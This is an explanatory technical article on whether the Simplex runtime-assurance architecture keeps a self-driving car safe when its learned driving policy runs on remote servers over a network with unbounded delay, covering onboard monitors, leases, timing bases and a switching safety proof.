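# Simplex Control with a Cloud-Hosted Driving Policy: Does the Safety Guarantee Survive Unbounded Network Delay?

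## The Simplex architecture and the driver in the cloud

The Simplex architecture is a design for control systems that contain a controller nobody has been able to verify. The unverified controller runs most of the time because it performs better. A simpler controller, which engineers have verified to be safe, runs alongside it, and a switching component gives the simpler controller control before the unverified one can bring the system into an unrecoverable state. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the design in the 1990s for industrial and military control software, and researchers now apply it to neural networks. Self-driving cars pose a new problem when their driving model runs on remote servers, because the model's commands must cross a mobile network with no guarantee of when or whether they will arrive. Whether the safety guarantee of Simplex survives this depends on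 which components run remotely.

### The parts

The *plant* is the physical system under control, in this case the car. The high-performance controller normally drives it. For a car with a remote driver, this controller is the *cloud policy*, a learned driving or planning model that runs on servers and sends commands to the car. The high-assurance controller, or *fallback controller*, is simple, runs onboard, and has been verified under stated assumptions. The *monitor*, or decision module, determines at each step which of the two controllers acts. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this same division for learned path tracking. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) assume that software failures occur only in the high-performance controller, and they require full verification of everything else.

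A car driving straight at a wall shows what the monitor has to work out. A state is *admissible* if it violates no safety requirement, so with a wall ahead every state in which the car has not hit it is admissible. That is a weak property. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the case of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no requirement yet and which no controller can save. The useful set is smaller. The *recoverable region* contains the states from which the fallback controller keeps every later state admissible. If the fallback controller brakes at a constant rate a, a car at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so at distance d from the wall it is in the recoverable region when

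v² < 2ad.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with brakes that deliver 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. It is recoverable when a stationary obstacle is 41 metres ahead but not when the obstacle is 39 metres ahead, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

Switching at the 40-metre mark would still be too late, because the monitor makes its decisions a fixed time apart, the *monitor period*, and a command that it lets through acts until the next decision. Suppose the period is a tenth of a second and the policy asks for an acceleration of 3 m/s². By the next decision the car has covered 2 metres and is doing 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to reject that command at any distance below about 43 metres. This check doesn't depend on whether accelerating was a good idea. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*,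 Lui Sha, the computer scientist most closely associated with the design, explains more generally that engineers often cannot tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but they can tell whether the state it leads to still lies within the margin, and a command that passes this test may run.

The region is harder to find for plants with more than two state variables. Foo describes Sha's method in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name. Each operating limit, such as a maximum engine speed, becomes a flat face of a many-sided body in the space of states, and the engineer computes the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. The ellipsoid comes from a Lyapunov function, whose value keeps falling while the fallback controller is running, so a state inside the ellipsoid stays inside and settles towards the target. The monitor switches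 to the fallback controller at the ellipsoid's boundary. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require computing a region in advance. At each decision, the monitor simulates the fallback controller forward from the present state and checks that every state on the way is admissible and that the last one is safe to remain in, such as standing still in a safe location. This method copes better with changing surroundings, but small errors grow as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

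Either way, the region is only as accurate as the model of the car. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the researchers chose a prediction horizon of 10 in simulation, but it allowed safety violations on their physical prototype. They raised it to 12 before letting a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, drive the vehicle around an urban test track.

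### Where the design came from

Simplex started from the problem of changing factory control software without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), written at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a line manager who did not want a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the code had brought the whole process down. The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers that vote, which gave no defence against design errors because every copy contained them. It also made upgrades nearly impossible, since the old computers would outvote an upgraded minority, and a bug in an upgraded majority would make the system fail.

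Their answer was to let the redundant controllers produce different outputs, so long as both met the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. They demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. These changes could improve the control performance but not degrade it. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented the design for the same purpose.

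Sha published the general argument in 2001 as "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It rests on three postulates, which University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on his slides, gives as: complexity breeds bugs; all bugs are not equal, in that the last few take far more effort to find than the first; and all budgets are finite. A formula that fits the first two makes the probability that a program runs for time t without failure

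R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is its complexity, E the effort that went into it and k a constant. Suppose now that a team splits its budget over three versions that vote. Each version gets a third of the effort, and its reliability drops from R to R³. Where a single version would have reached 0.90, each of the three reaches 0.73, and a majority of them is right with probability 0.82. The same arithmetic does favour voting once R exceeds about 0.96, but only if the versions fail independently of one another. That is hard to arrange, and *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) adds that even small probabilities of correlated faults eat up much of the gain.

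Sha's alternative is to reduce C for the part that matters. In his sorting example, correct order is critical and speed is only desirable. An unverified fast program sorts the list through a verified interface that lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. A single pass through the list then checks the result. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The slow program also takes over if the fast one has not finished when a timer runs out, so a late answer has the same consequence as a wrong one even without a network.

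His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two control laws in addition to redundant flight computer hardware. Boeing developed the normal one specifically for the 777 to give optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one derives from the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years and which engineers understood well. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. Both controllers are on board, so neither depends on a response from a distant server.

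Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. Both properties make the architecture attractive for learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces how the design spread from online updates to security and then to deep learning. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller even with the safety mechanism in place.

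### Switching and filtering

Simplex is a type of run time assurance, a family of designs that differ in how they handle a bad command. A switching design discards the command and gives control to the fallback controller. The unverified controller can be a person. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

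At each step, a filtering design solves an optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the requested one. This makes its interventions gentler than those of a switching design. If the policy is still commanding 3 m/s² near the wall, a switching car brakes hard, while a filtering car first accelerates a little less and brakes only as the margin runs out. A filter can also use any safe manoeuvre, whereas a switching design is limited to situations that its particular fallback controller can recover from.

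But a filter needs a command to correct. If no message has arrived, it cannot pick the action closest to the requested command, so the designer must supply a default behaviour, which amounts to a fallback controller. Switching is therefore the more basic of the two designs for a car whose driving policy runs on a server.

### The path of one command

The main reasons for putting the driver on a server are the size of the model and the cost of the hardware to run it. In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, a feasibility study set in New York City, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) estimate that a single pass through a large vision-language-action model (one that takes in images and language and produces driving actions) takes about 60 trillion operations. Hardware sized for that load would sit idle in a private car for the roughly 95 percent of the day that the car is parked, whereas servers can share their processors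 among the cars on the road. Updating a fleet's model is also the upgrade problem of 1995 on a larger scale, and with servers the operator can do it in one place.

A command from such a model starts with data from the car's cameras and lidar (a laser scanner). According to Parsa and colleagues, capturing and aligning this data takes 5 milliseconds. Reducing it onboard to compact features takes another 5 to 8. The car then waits for its share of the uplink, which takes almost no time in an empty cell but can exceed 50 milliseconds in a crowded one. Radio transmission, including any retransmissions, typically takes 0.1 to 4 milliseconds, and the route from the base station to the server site takes 0.5 to 10. At the site, the request may wait up to about 5 milliseconds for a free processor. The model then runs for about 1 millisecond if it is a compact network, or about 145 if it is a vision-language-action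 model on 2025 hardware. The result returns over the downlink in 1 or 2 milliseconds, and the car spends 3 more on safety checks and on passing the command to the steering and brakes.

For the largest model, this adds up to 160 to 182 milliseconds, not counting any wait for the uplink. A car at 20 m/s travels more than 3 metres in that time. The *round-trip delay* covers only the part of the chain between sending the sensor data and receiving the command, so the scene a command responds to is always somewhat older than the round-trip delay.

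None of these figures is an upper bound. Parsa and colleagues model the radio and routing delays with exponential-tailed distributions, so longer delays are less likely but never impossible. A lost message has no delay value to add to the sum.

### Three placements

The definition of Simplex does not specify where its parts run. The fallback controller has to be in the car so that it is available when the connection drops, but designers can choose where to put the rest. Each arrangement can be judged by two properties, safety and liveness. *Safety* means that nothing bad ever happens, which here means that the car never enters an inadmissible state. *Liveness* means that something wanted eventually happens, which here means that the car reaches its destination.

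**Only the policy runs in the cloud.** The monitor, the fallback controller and the sensing they need stay onboard. *Risk-Adaptive Edge–Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) follows this pattern: a large remote model gives tactical advice when the traffic warrants it, while validation of the advice, control of the actuators and emergency intervention remain local. The policy can also be split between the server and the vehicle. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the large part of a robot's model runs on the server using delayed images, and a small onboard part combines its output with a fresh image to produce the action. The onboard part is learned too, so the monitor must still check its output. Simplex was always meant to cope with a high-performance controller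 that responds late, and Wang and colleagues list large computational delays among the software failures they consider. But a network delay with no upper bound is a harder problem than a slow computation on an onboard processor. The remaining questions are whether the guarantee holds however late the command arrives, even if it never does, and what the car should do in the meantime.

**Policy and monitor in the cloud.** Computing power alone is a weak reason to move the monitor to the cloud along with the policy. The monitor in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision over 81,749 decisions on the physical vehicle, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A monitor that has to predict the movements of other traffic would need more computing time, though, and an operator who already computes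 those predictions on a server may be tempted to run the monitor there too. Sha requires engineers to verify, among other properties, that the simple, trusted components meet their timing constraints. In the 1995 design with three voting computers, the voters removed a faulty leader within two of the longest sampling periods after its fault became detectable. What can replace such a bound when the monitor's decision has to cross a network with unbounded delay?

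**Policy and the monitor's perception in the cloud.** Here the monitor runs in the car and on time, but it checks each command against positions of other cars and pedestrians that come from the server. A designer can end up with this arrangement almost by accident. In the split Parsa and colleagues consider that needs the least onboard computing, the car uploads its raw sensor data and keeps only enough computing power to compress them, 5 trillion operations per second compared with the 3,000 trillion the full model would need. Unless someone adds a separate perception system, such a car can't detect other road users without the server.

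Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, encountered a small version of this problem on a networked testbed of model cars, which relied on a separate camera system for their positions and sometimes collided. Her Simplex version of the system reported cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time and attached a confidence to each position, so that a car could be stopped when its location was in doubt. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the pairing of a learned component with a verifiable one from control to perception. When perception runs on a server, however, even a correct position is *stale data* by the time it reaches the car, because it describes an earlier state of the world. This raises the question of what a verified monitor can establish about the present from data that has no limit on its age.

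## What unbounded delay means and what an onboard clock can still decide

Suppose the car has sent a camera frame to the server and is waiting for a command. The network determines what the monitor can infer while no command has arrived. Four network conditions need to be distinguished, because a design that works under one can fail under another.

*Delay with a known limit* is the easiest to handle. If the network guarantees a reply within 200 milliseconds and none has arrived after 201, something has broken. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, call a system *synchronous* when it has known limits on both message delay and the relative speeds of its processors.

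*Delay with an unknown limit* has a maximum, but the designer doesn't know it and so can't put it in the program. For example, every reply may arrive within 700 milliseconds, but nobody can say so in advance. Dwork and colleagues call this *partial synchrony*, and they use the same term for a network whose limit is known but only starts to hold at some unknown time. A car in a congested radio cell that will eventually clear is roughly in this second situation.

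Unbounded delay makes the system *asynchronous*. Every reply still arrives, but for any time limit the designer picks, some reply may take longer. The typical delay can still be 60 milliseconds all year.

*Loss* means that the reply never arrives. Veríssimo, Casimiro and Fetzer (2000), in *The Timely Computing Base*, treat it as an extreme case of lateness. If an event is due by time t and happens at t′, they count a timing failure whenever

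t < t′ ≤ ∞,

and they call t′ − t the lateness. A lost message is infinitely late, so a design that tolerates every degree of lateness also tolerates loss. For this reason *unbounded delay* can cover both.

A mobile network belongs with the last two conditions, at least for safety purposes. *Safety Kernel for Cooperative Sensor-Based Systems* (da Costa, Craveiro and colleagues, 2013) states that in wireless networks it is very hard or even impossible to define bounds that are both safe and small enough. An operator could declare a limit of ten seconds and almost always be right, but a car at 20 m/s covers 200 metres in that time.

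### Slow or dead

Without a known limit on delay, a receiver cannot tell a slow sender from a crashed one. If the car has received nothing by 300 milliseconds, the server may have crashed just after receiving the frame, or it may be working normally and its reply will arrive at 301 milliseconds. The car has the same information in both cases, so any rule for deciding whether the server has crashed must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in one. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the reply could arrive later still.

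This is a serious problem for computers that have to agree on something. Veríssimo (2006), in *Travelling through Wormholes*, recounts the 1985 FLP impossibility result that any deterministic agreement protocol for an asynchronous system may run forever if even one process can crash. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* considers picking a timeout and treating any slower processor as faulty, but rejects this because too short a timeout would mark working processors as faulty.

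The car can use this fix because its monitor only has to check whether an acceptable command has arrived by a certain reading of the onboard clock. Both the arrival and the reading happen inside the car, so the monitor doesn't have to determine whether the server is alive. If the command arrives 10 milliseconds after the timer runs out, the monitor has raised a false alarm about the server, and the fallback controller has braked unnecessarily. The passengers lose some time and comfort, but they are still safe provided that the car was in the recoverable region when the fallback controller took over. A timeout that is too long is dangerous because the car may leave that region while it waits. The designer can therefore set the timeout from how long the car can wait and still be recoverable, without estimating the network delay.

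A late command may have been right for a scene that no longer exists, so the monitor must either discard it or check it against the current state as it would a new command.

### Which promises survive

A finite recording can prove that a car violated a safety property, because it can show the car entering an unsafe state. It cannot prove that the car violated the liveness property of eventually reaching its destination, because a car that has stood at the kerb for an hour may still arrive. That car also satisfies the safety property, as long as the kerb is a safe place to stand.

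Adding a deadline to a requirement makes it a safety property in the technical sense, because it can then fail at a definite moment. "The car arrives by six o'clock" has failed if the car has not arrived by one second past six. *Timing Failure Detection with a Timely Computing Base* (Casimiro and Veríssimo, 1999) also classes timeliness with safety. "Every command arrives within 200 milliseconds" is therefore a safety property too, and the network will sooner or later violate it. A proof that the car is safe can assume deadlines for the brakes, the monitor and the fallback controller, but it must not assume one for the network.

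Distributed computing has long separated guarantees of safety from guarantees of progress. The DISC conference's citation for the 2007 Dijkstra Prize, awarded to a paper by Dwork and colleagues, describes algorithms that provide safety at all times, even in completely asynchronous runs. Progress has to wait until network conditions improve. The same holds for the car. If only the cloud policy can find the way and the network never delivers another message, no onboard mechanism can complete the journey. Robot fleets already face a choice between central and decentralised control. *Provably safe multi robot coordination with unreliable communication*, which defines liveness as the robots eventually reaching their goals, observes that industry still prefers central control for its predictable behaviour and provable guarantees, even though decentralised methods cope better with communication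 failures.

### A small part that keeps time

An onboard timeout presupposes some component whose timing engineers can trust. Veríssimo and colleagues gave this component a general form, the *Timely Computing Base*. As Veríssimo and Casimiro (1999) explain in an earlier report, also titled *The Timely Computing Base*, the name echoes the trusted computing base of computer security, the small set of parts on which a system's security depends. Most of the system, the *payload*, may be as slow and irregular as it likes. Each site also has a small module with three guaranteed properties:

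- a known upper limit on its processing time;
- a known upper limit on the drift of its clock, that is, on how much faster or slower than real time the clock runs;
- a known upper limit on the delay of messages between the modules at different sites, which travel over a separate control channel.

The module offers the payload three services, none of which makes the payload run faster. It can run a short function before a deadline or hold it back until a given time. It can measure how long an operation took. It can also detect a missed deadline and immediately run a prepared response.

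Veríssimo and colleagues illustrate this with a heater. A sensor sends temperature readings to a controller, which works out a setting and sends it to the burner. Each new reading must reach the controller within a time D2 of the last one, and the burner must acknowledge its command within a time D1 of the reading. When a reading arrives, the controller signals the module to cancel the previous D2 timer and start new timers for both limits. If either timer runs out, the module switches off the heater itself, because the controller is part of the payload and might take any length of time to respond.

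Applications of this type can be *fail-safe*, meaning that a function of known duration can bring them to a safe condition. *Using the Timely Computing Base for Dependable QoS Adaptation* treats another type, in which applications adapt to the timing they observe, for instance by relaxing a time limit when the network slows down. A cloud-driven car resembles the heater, but it has no off switch. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds and 40 metres, and the car may not stop in a good place. The fallback controller takes the place of the switch and has to start while there is still room for the whole manoeuvre.

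The car also lacks the control channel, because no network operator can guarantee a maximum delivery time between a moving car and a server, whatever the messages' priority. Casimiro and Veríssimo show that a clock with bounded drift is enough to detect late events, but that *perfect* timing failure detection requires a synchronous part of the system, including the channel. Perfect detection means catching every missed deadline within a known time and never reporting a clearly punctual event as late. The channel is needed when one site must learn about a deadline at another, as when a server has to know within a second that its command failed to reach the car. The car doesn't need it to tell whether a command arrived in time, because it already has both the deadline and the event.

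Veríssimo later generalised the idea under the name of *wormholes*. A wormhole is a subsystem with stronger properties than the system around it, which can reach it only through a defined interface. It may connect several sites or, as the car needs, exist at a single site. Earlier work on partial synchrony assumed that the whole system would meet its timing bounds for long enough, whereas the designer of a wormhole builds one part to meet them. Veríssimo argues that a timing assumption about a local function deserves more confidence than one about a message, because engineers can build a computer that almost always finishes the function within a known time but have no comparable way to make messages on an open network arrive within a known time.

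He also warns that adding a watchdog, a hardware timer that triggers an action if it is not reset in time, does not solve the timing problem of an ordinary computer, though designers often assume it does. The timer fires on time, but the program it starts runs on the ordinary computer and may wait behind other tasks. The timely part of the car must therefore contain everything between the timer and the brakes: the fallback controller, the processor time it needs and the connection to the actuators. Casimiro and Veríssimo also require that nothing bypass the module to reach time-critical resources. For the car, this means that cloud commands may reach the steering or brakes only through the monitor.

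Veríssimo and colleagues also include a switch that halts the whole site if the module misses one of its own deadlines. Halting works for a heater that loses power when its computer stops. But if the computer in a moving car halts, nothing applies the brakes, so the car needs a second computer or brakes that engage when the signal disappears.

### Cooperating vehicles: the KARYON project

The European project KARYON (October 2011 to December 2014), coordinated by António Casimiro, applied this division to vehicles that drive in close formation by exchanging radio messages. Its *safety kernel* runs in the predictable part of the system and selects a *level of service*, a driving mode that is safe under stated assumptions. In the CORDIS interview *Safe, affordable technology opens the way to automated transport*, Casimiro gives the example of a minimum distance between vehicles that is safe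 up to some maximum communication delay. The kernel continually checks whether the delay stays below that maximum. If it doesn't, the kernel switches to a mode with a larger distance or a lower speed. If communication fails completely, the vehicle drives using only its own sensors.

Vehicles in a formation must also use the same level, which brings back the agreement problem. Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2014), in *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures*, cite a result that any agreement algorithm of r rounds over an unreliable network leaves a probability of disagreement of at least 1/(r+1). They therefore gave up guaranteed agreement and limited how long a disagreement can last. In every round, each vehicle broadcasts the highest level it can support. A vehicle that has not heard from all the others by the end of the round drops to the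 lowest level and announces this in the next round. The others then drop to the lowest level whether they receive the announcement or miss it. The vehicles can disagree for at most one round, even if all radio communication fails.

In simulation, with about 14 percent of packets lost, groups of four or more vehicles all stayed at the highest level more than 98 percent of the time when rounds lasted at least 260 milliseconds. Rounds of 160 milliseconds left time for only two transmissions, and vehicles switched between levels more often. Longer rounds reduce these false alarms but prolong the disagreement. The protocol also has a known gap. If the leading vehicle has to brake within two rounds of the first lost message, the vehicles behind may not have increased their following distances yet. With 260-millisecond rounds, that is about half a second, or 10 metres at 20 m/s, and the normal following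 distance has to allow for it.

The project also ran the architecture on scaled vehicles. Casimiro, Morales and colleagues (2014), in *Vehicular coordination via a safety kernel in the gulliver test-bed*, combined the safety kernel, the agreement protocol, a map of nearby objects built from local and remote sensors, and a driver component that plans the trajectory for the agreed level. The tests showed that these parts work together on real hardware and that planners similar to existing ones fit into the architecture. They were a pilot demonstration and don't show how often full-size cars would fall back in traffic. Casimiro told CORDIS that the project had never expected its work to become mature enough for a product.

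If the radio fails, KARYON's vehicles drop to their lowest level, ordinary driving with adaptive cruise control. They take up more road space and use more fuel, but they still reach their destination. This is an advantage over a cloud-driven car whose fallback controller can only stop.

Morales-Ponce and colleagues assume that a message arrives within 100 milliseconds or not at all. No real radio network guarantees this, but a receiver can enforce it by discarding any message that arrives later. This turns unbounded delay into message loss, which the protocol tolerates. The same method works for cloud commands if the car can tell how old a message is.

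### Authority that expires

If the cloud policy could drive until someone withdrew its authority, the withdrawal might have to cross the same network that had just failed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) solves the corresponding problem for file servers. Computers keep local copies of files, and the server must not let anyone change a file while another computer relies on an old copy. If that computer has crashed, the server could wait forever for its consent. So the server grants a *lease* on each copy, a right that lapses after a fixed term unless the holder renews it. If the holder doesn't answer, the server waits for the term to end and then proceeds. Crashes and lost messages can slow the system but don't affect its correctness, and short terms limit the slowdown.

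Each command that the monitor accepts renews the cloud policy's control of the car for a limited period, the *expiry time*, whose length depends on the car's situation. If the monitor accepts no further command before that period ends by the car's own clock, the fallback controller takes over without needing any message. The timer should run by default, and only an accepted command should extend it, so that a stalled program can't prevent it from starting.

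For file servers, the lease depends on two clocks. According to SlideShare's *[Paper Reading] Leases*, a set of slides on the paper, if the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the holder may keep using a right that has expired by the server's clock, while the opposite errors only cause extra traffic. When the monitor both grants and times the lease, there is only one clock, and only its rate matters. An hour's error in the time of day has no effect on the lease.

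Veríssimo and colleagues give the bound needed for the calculation. If the clock's rate is off by at most a fraction ρ, and taking a measurement adds an error of at most δ, then the measured length M of an interval that really lasts D satisfies

(1 − ρ)D − δ ≤ M ≤ (1 + ρ)D + δ.

If the fallback controller must act within a true time L, it is therefore enough to start it when the clock shows (1 − ρ)L − δ. For L of half a second, a drift ρ of one part in ten thousand and a measurement error δ of 0.1 milliseconds, the correction is 0.15 milliseconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 3 millimetres. The exact limit on drift hardly matters, but there must be one, because the lease would never expire if the clock stopped. A network time service that sets the clock back could also keep the lease from expiring, so the monitor needs a counter that only runs forward.

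### How old is a command?

A lease must start from the time the sensors captured the scene to which the command responds. A message may sit in a buffer for eight seconds and then reach the car along with several others. If the lease started on arrival, each message would renew the cloud policy's authority as if it were new.

The car can measure the age of the scene behind each command without relying on the server's clock. It numbers each frame and records the capture time on its own clock before aligning and compressing the data. The server returns the frame's number with the command. When the command arrives, the monitor looks up the capture time and subtracts it from the current time on the car's clock. The resulting age includes the time spent in the uplink, the server's queue and the model. Casimiro and Veríssimo use a related round-trip method to bound delays between sites, also without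 synchronised clocks. If the server stamped the command with its own time instead, the car would need a guaranteed limit on the difference between the two clocks. Morales-Ponce and colleagues rely on a common time and suggest satellite positioning as its source, but satellite signals can fail in tunnels.

The method depends on the server returning the right frame number. Veríssimo and colleagues assume that components may respond late or not at all but never deliver wrong values, and an unverified policy on a remote machine doesn't guarantee this. Cryptographic authentication can stop an outsider from altering the number in transit, but faulty server software could still attach a recent frame's number to a command computed from an old frame. A monitor that checks every command against the car's own current sensor data can tolerate this mistake because it doesn't rely on the server for the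 state of the road.

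## The switching guarantee and its proof

Every T seconds (the monitor period), the monitor reads the car's own sensors, checks the newest command from the cloud policy and decides which controller drives next. The decision takes effect a short time ε later, because the computer takes time to finish the check and the actuators take time to respond. Until then, the previous decision stays in force. If the computer finishes early, it holds the result back so that ε is always the same.

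The check therefore has to look T + ε seconds ahead. The car continues under the previous decision for ε seconds and then follows the new command for T seconds. The monitor accepts the command only if

- every state that the car could reach in that time is admissible, and
- every state that it could be in at the end lies in the recoverable region.

If the command fails either test or there is no command, the fallback controller drives for the next period. "Could reach" allows for sensor errors, wind, slopes and imprecise brakes, so the monitor has to check every possible outcome, not just the most likely one.

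*Theorem.* If the car starts in the recoverable region with the fallback controller driving, and the monitor applies this rule at every decision, then every state the car reaches is admissible.

### The proof

Decisions take effect at times ε, T + ε, 2T + ε and so on. The proof shows by induction that at each of these times the car is in the recoverable region and has been in admissible states until then.

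Before the first of these moments, the fallback controller is driving from a recoverable state, so every state is admissible. The car also stays in the recoverable region, because if the fallback controller keeps all later states admissible from one state, it does the same from every state the car then reaches.

Suppose the claim holds at one of these moments. If the fallback controller drives next, the same argument shows that the claim holds at the next moment. If a cloud command acts next, the monitor accepted it only after verifying that every state up to the next moment is admissible and that the car will then be in the recoverable region. The claim therefore holds at the next moment in both cases and, by induction, at all of them.

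The second test checks that a command will leave the car somewhere the fallback controller can handle. If the monitor rejects the next command, the fallback controller has to take over from there.

The proof uses T, ε, the car's dynamics and the fallback controller, but not the round-trip delay. The network can affect the car only through the command that is present when the monitor decides, and the proof covers every possible command, including one that is eight seconds old, one that repeats a command the car has already followed, and one that would apply full throttle towards a wall. The monitor applies the same check to all of them. If no command arrives, the fallback controller drives.

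*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. It also recommends that engineers document the assumptions under which each learned component operates, such as latency bounds. A cloud policy has no latency bound, but the car's safety doesn't depend on one.

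### Published versions of the theorem

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes the same check in words. The check assumes that the unverified controller acts for one more interval and the fallback controller acts from then on. If the system could reach an inadmissible state before or after the switch, the unverified controller may not continue.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) prove a stricter version in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. Their monitor switches to the fallback controller if any command, not just the current one, could take the robot out of its safe set within two monitor periods. It needs the second period because the fallback controller also runs at intervals and may not act immediately after the switch. The fallback controller must keep the robot in the safe set from every state in that set. A car's admissible states don't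 meet this condition because they include the car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, so the recoverable region has to serve as the safe set.

In Desai and colleagues' safety proof, only the monitor and the fallback controller have to run on time. They also require the unverified controller to run at least once per monitor period, which seems to rule out a cloud policy. However, they impose this condition to make transitions between controllers smooth, and no step of the safety proof uses it.

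The proof also requires a known set of possible outputs, because "any command" means any command from that set. A car's hardware sets the limits. If the motor can deliver at most 2 m/s², a command for 50 m/s² has the same effect as a command for 2 m/s².

### Five premises

The theorem depends on five premises about the car:

1. The monitor, the fallback controller and the path to the actuators run onboard and finish within a known time.
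2. The monitor uses current measurements from the car's own sensors.
3. When no acceptable command is present, the car switches to the fallback controller or to a backup trajectory, a stored sequence of commands that the monitor has already checked.
4. From every recoverable state, the fallback controller keeps the car in admissible states with onboard resources alone.
5. The car starts in the recoverable region.

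None of the premises involves the network, but a designer can make one depend on it by placing the wrong component on the server. For example, if the server supplies the positions of other road users, the monitor no longer has current measurements. The premise about the fallback controller can fail even with a perfect connection, because other road users may do things that the controller's designers ruled out. The timing and starting premises concern only the car.

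### A car and a fixed obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. Its fallback controller brakes at b = 6 m/s², its motor can accelerate it at no more than 2 m/s², and the monitor period is 0.1 seconds. For now, let the onboard delay be zero. Braking from 20 m/s takes v²/(2b) = 33.3 metres, so at this speed the edge of the recoverable region is 33.3 metres from the obstacle.

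If the car accelerates at a for a time τ = T + ε and then brakes, it needs a gap of

vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/2b.

The first two terms are the distance covered under the cloud command, and the last is the braking distance from the new speed.

| Cloud command | Distance covered in 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 20.2 m/s | 34.00 m | 36.0 m |
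| Hold speed | 2.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 33.33 m | 35.3 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1.99 m | 19.8 m/s | 32.67 m | 34.7 m |

A monitor that doesn't check the command has to assume the worst one, so it needs 36.0 metres. If it checks the command, it can let the car hold its speed down to a distance of 35.3 metres. The two-period rule of Desai and colleagues would switch at 38.7 metres.

Suppose the gap is 36.5 metres and the cloud policy commands the car to hold its speed. The monitor accepts the command. A tenth of a second later the gap is 34.5 metres, but holding speed again would require 35.3 metres, so the monitor rejects the same command. The fallback controller brakes, and the car stops 1.2 metres short of the obstacle. If the connection had failed right after the first command, the monitor would have had no new command to check, so the fallback controller would have braked at the same moment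 and the car would have stopped in the same place.

These gaps are the same whether replies take 60 milliseconds or a minute. If the car had to wait for the server's order to brake, every second of possible delay would add 20 metres to the gap it needed, and with unbounded delay no gap would be enough.

Onboard delay adds about 27 centimetres to the gap for every 10 milliseconds, which is acceptable as long as the delay has a known limit.

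The theorem guarantees safety but not liveness, so the network still affects how the car drives. Applied literally, the rule makes the car brake whenever a command is missing, even on an empty road. Braking at 6 m/s² for one missed period slows the car by 0.6 m/s, which is unpleasant for the passengers, and a long outage stops it.

### Neural Simplex

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to neural networks that keep learning while in use. One test system is close to the car example: a simulated rover that drives to a target among fixed obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s², and measures distances with 32 sensors around its edge. A state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least as far away as the braking distance, plus a safety distance of 20 centimetres, plus 1 centimetre for anything that protrudes between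 two sensor beams. At top speed the total is 41 centimetres. Every tenth of a second, the monitor simulates the network's command for one step and switches to the fallback controller if the resulting state would be unrecoverable.

The fallback controller brakes to a stop, turns the rover to a random safe heading and drives off slowly enough to remain recoverable. Control returns to the network once the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. The distance between the two thresholds prevents the controllers from alternating at every step.

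Returning control to the driving policy matters more when the policy runs in the cloud than when it runs onboard. Phan and colleagues note that early versions of Simplex disabled the unverified controller after a bad command until someone re-enabled it by hand. Under that rule, a single lost message from a cloud policy could end the journey. Even an automatic return can be slow. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, a required dwell time of 12.45 seconds kept the system in its high-assurance mode for long stretches.

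Phan and colleagues' second rule for returning control simulates the neural network and the plant together for several steps and checks that no new switch would follow. A car can't use this rule with a cloud policy because it would have to query the server for the policy's action in each simulated state, whereas the rover's distance rule needs only sensor readings.

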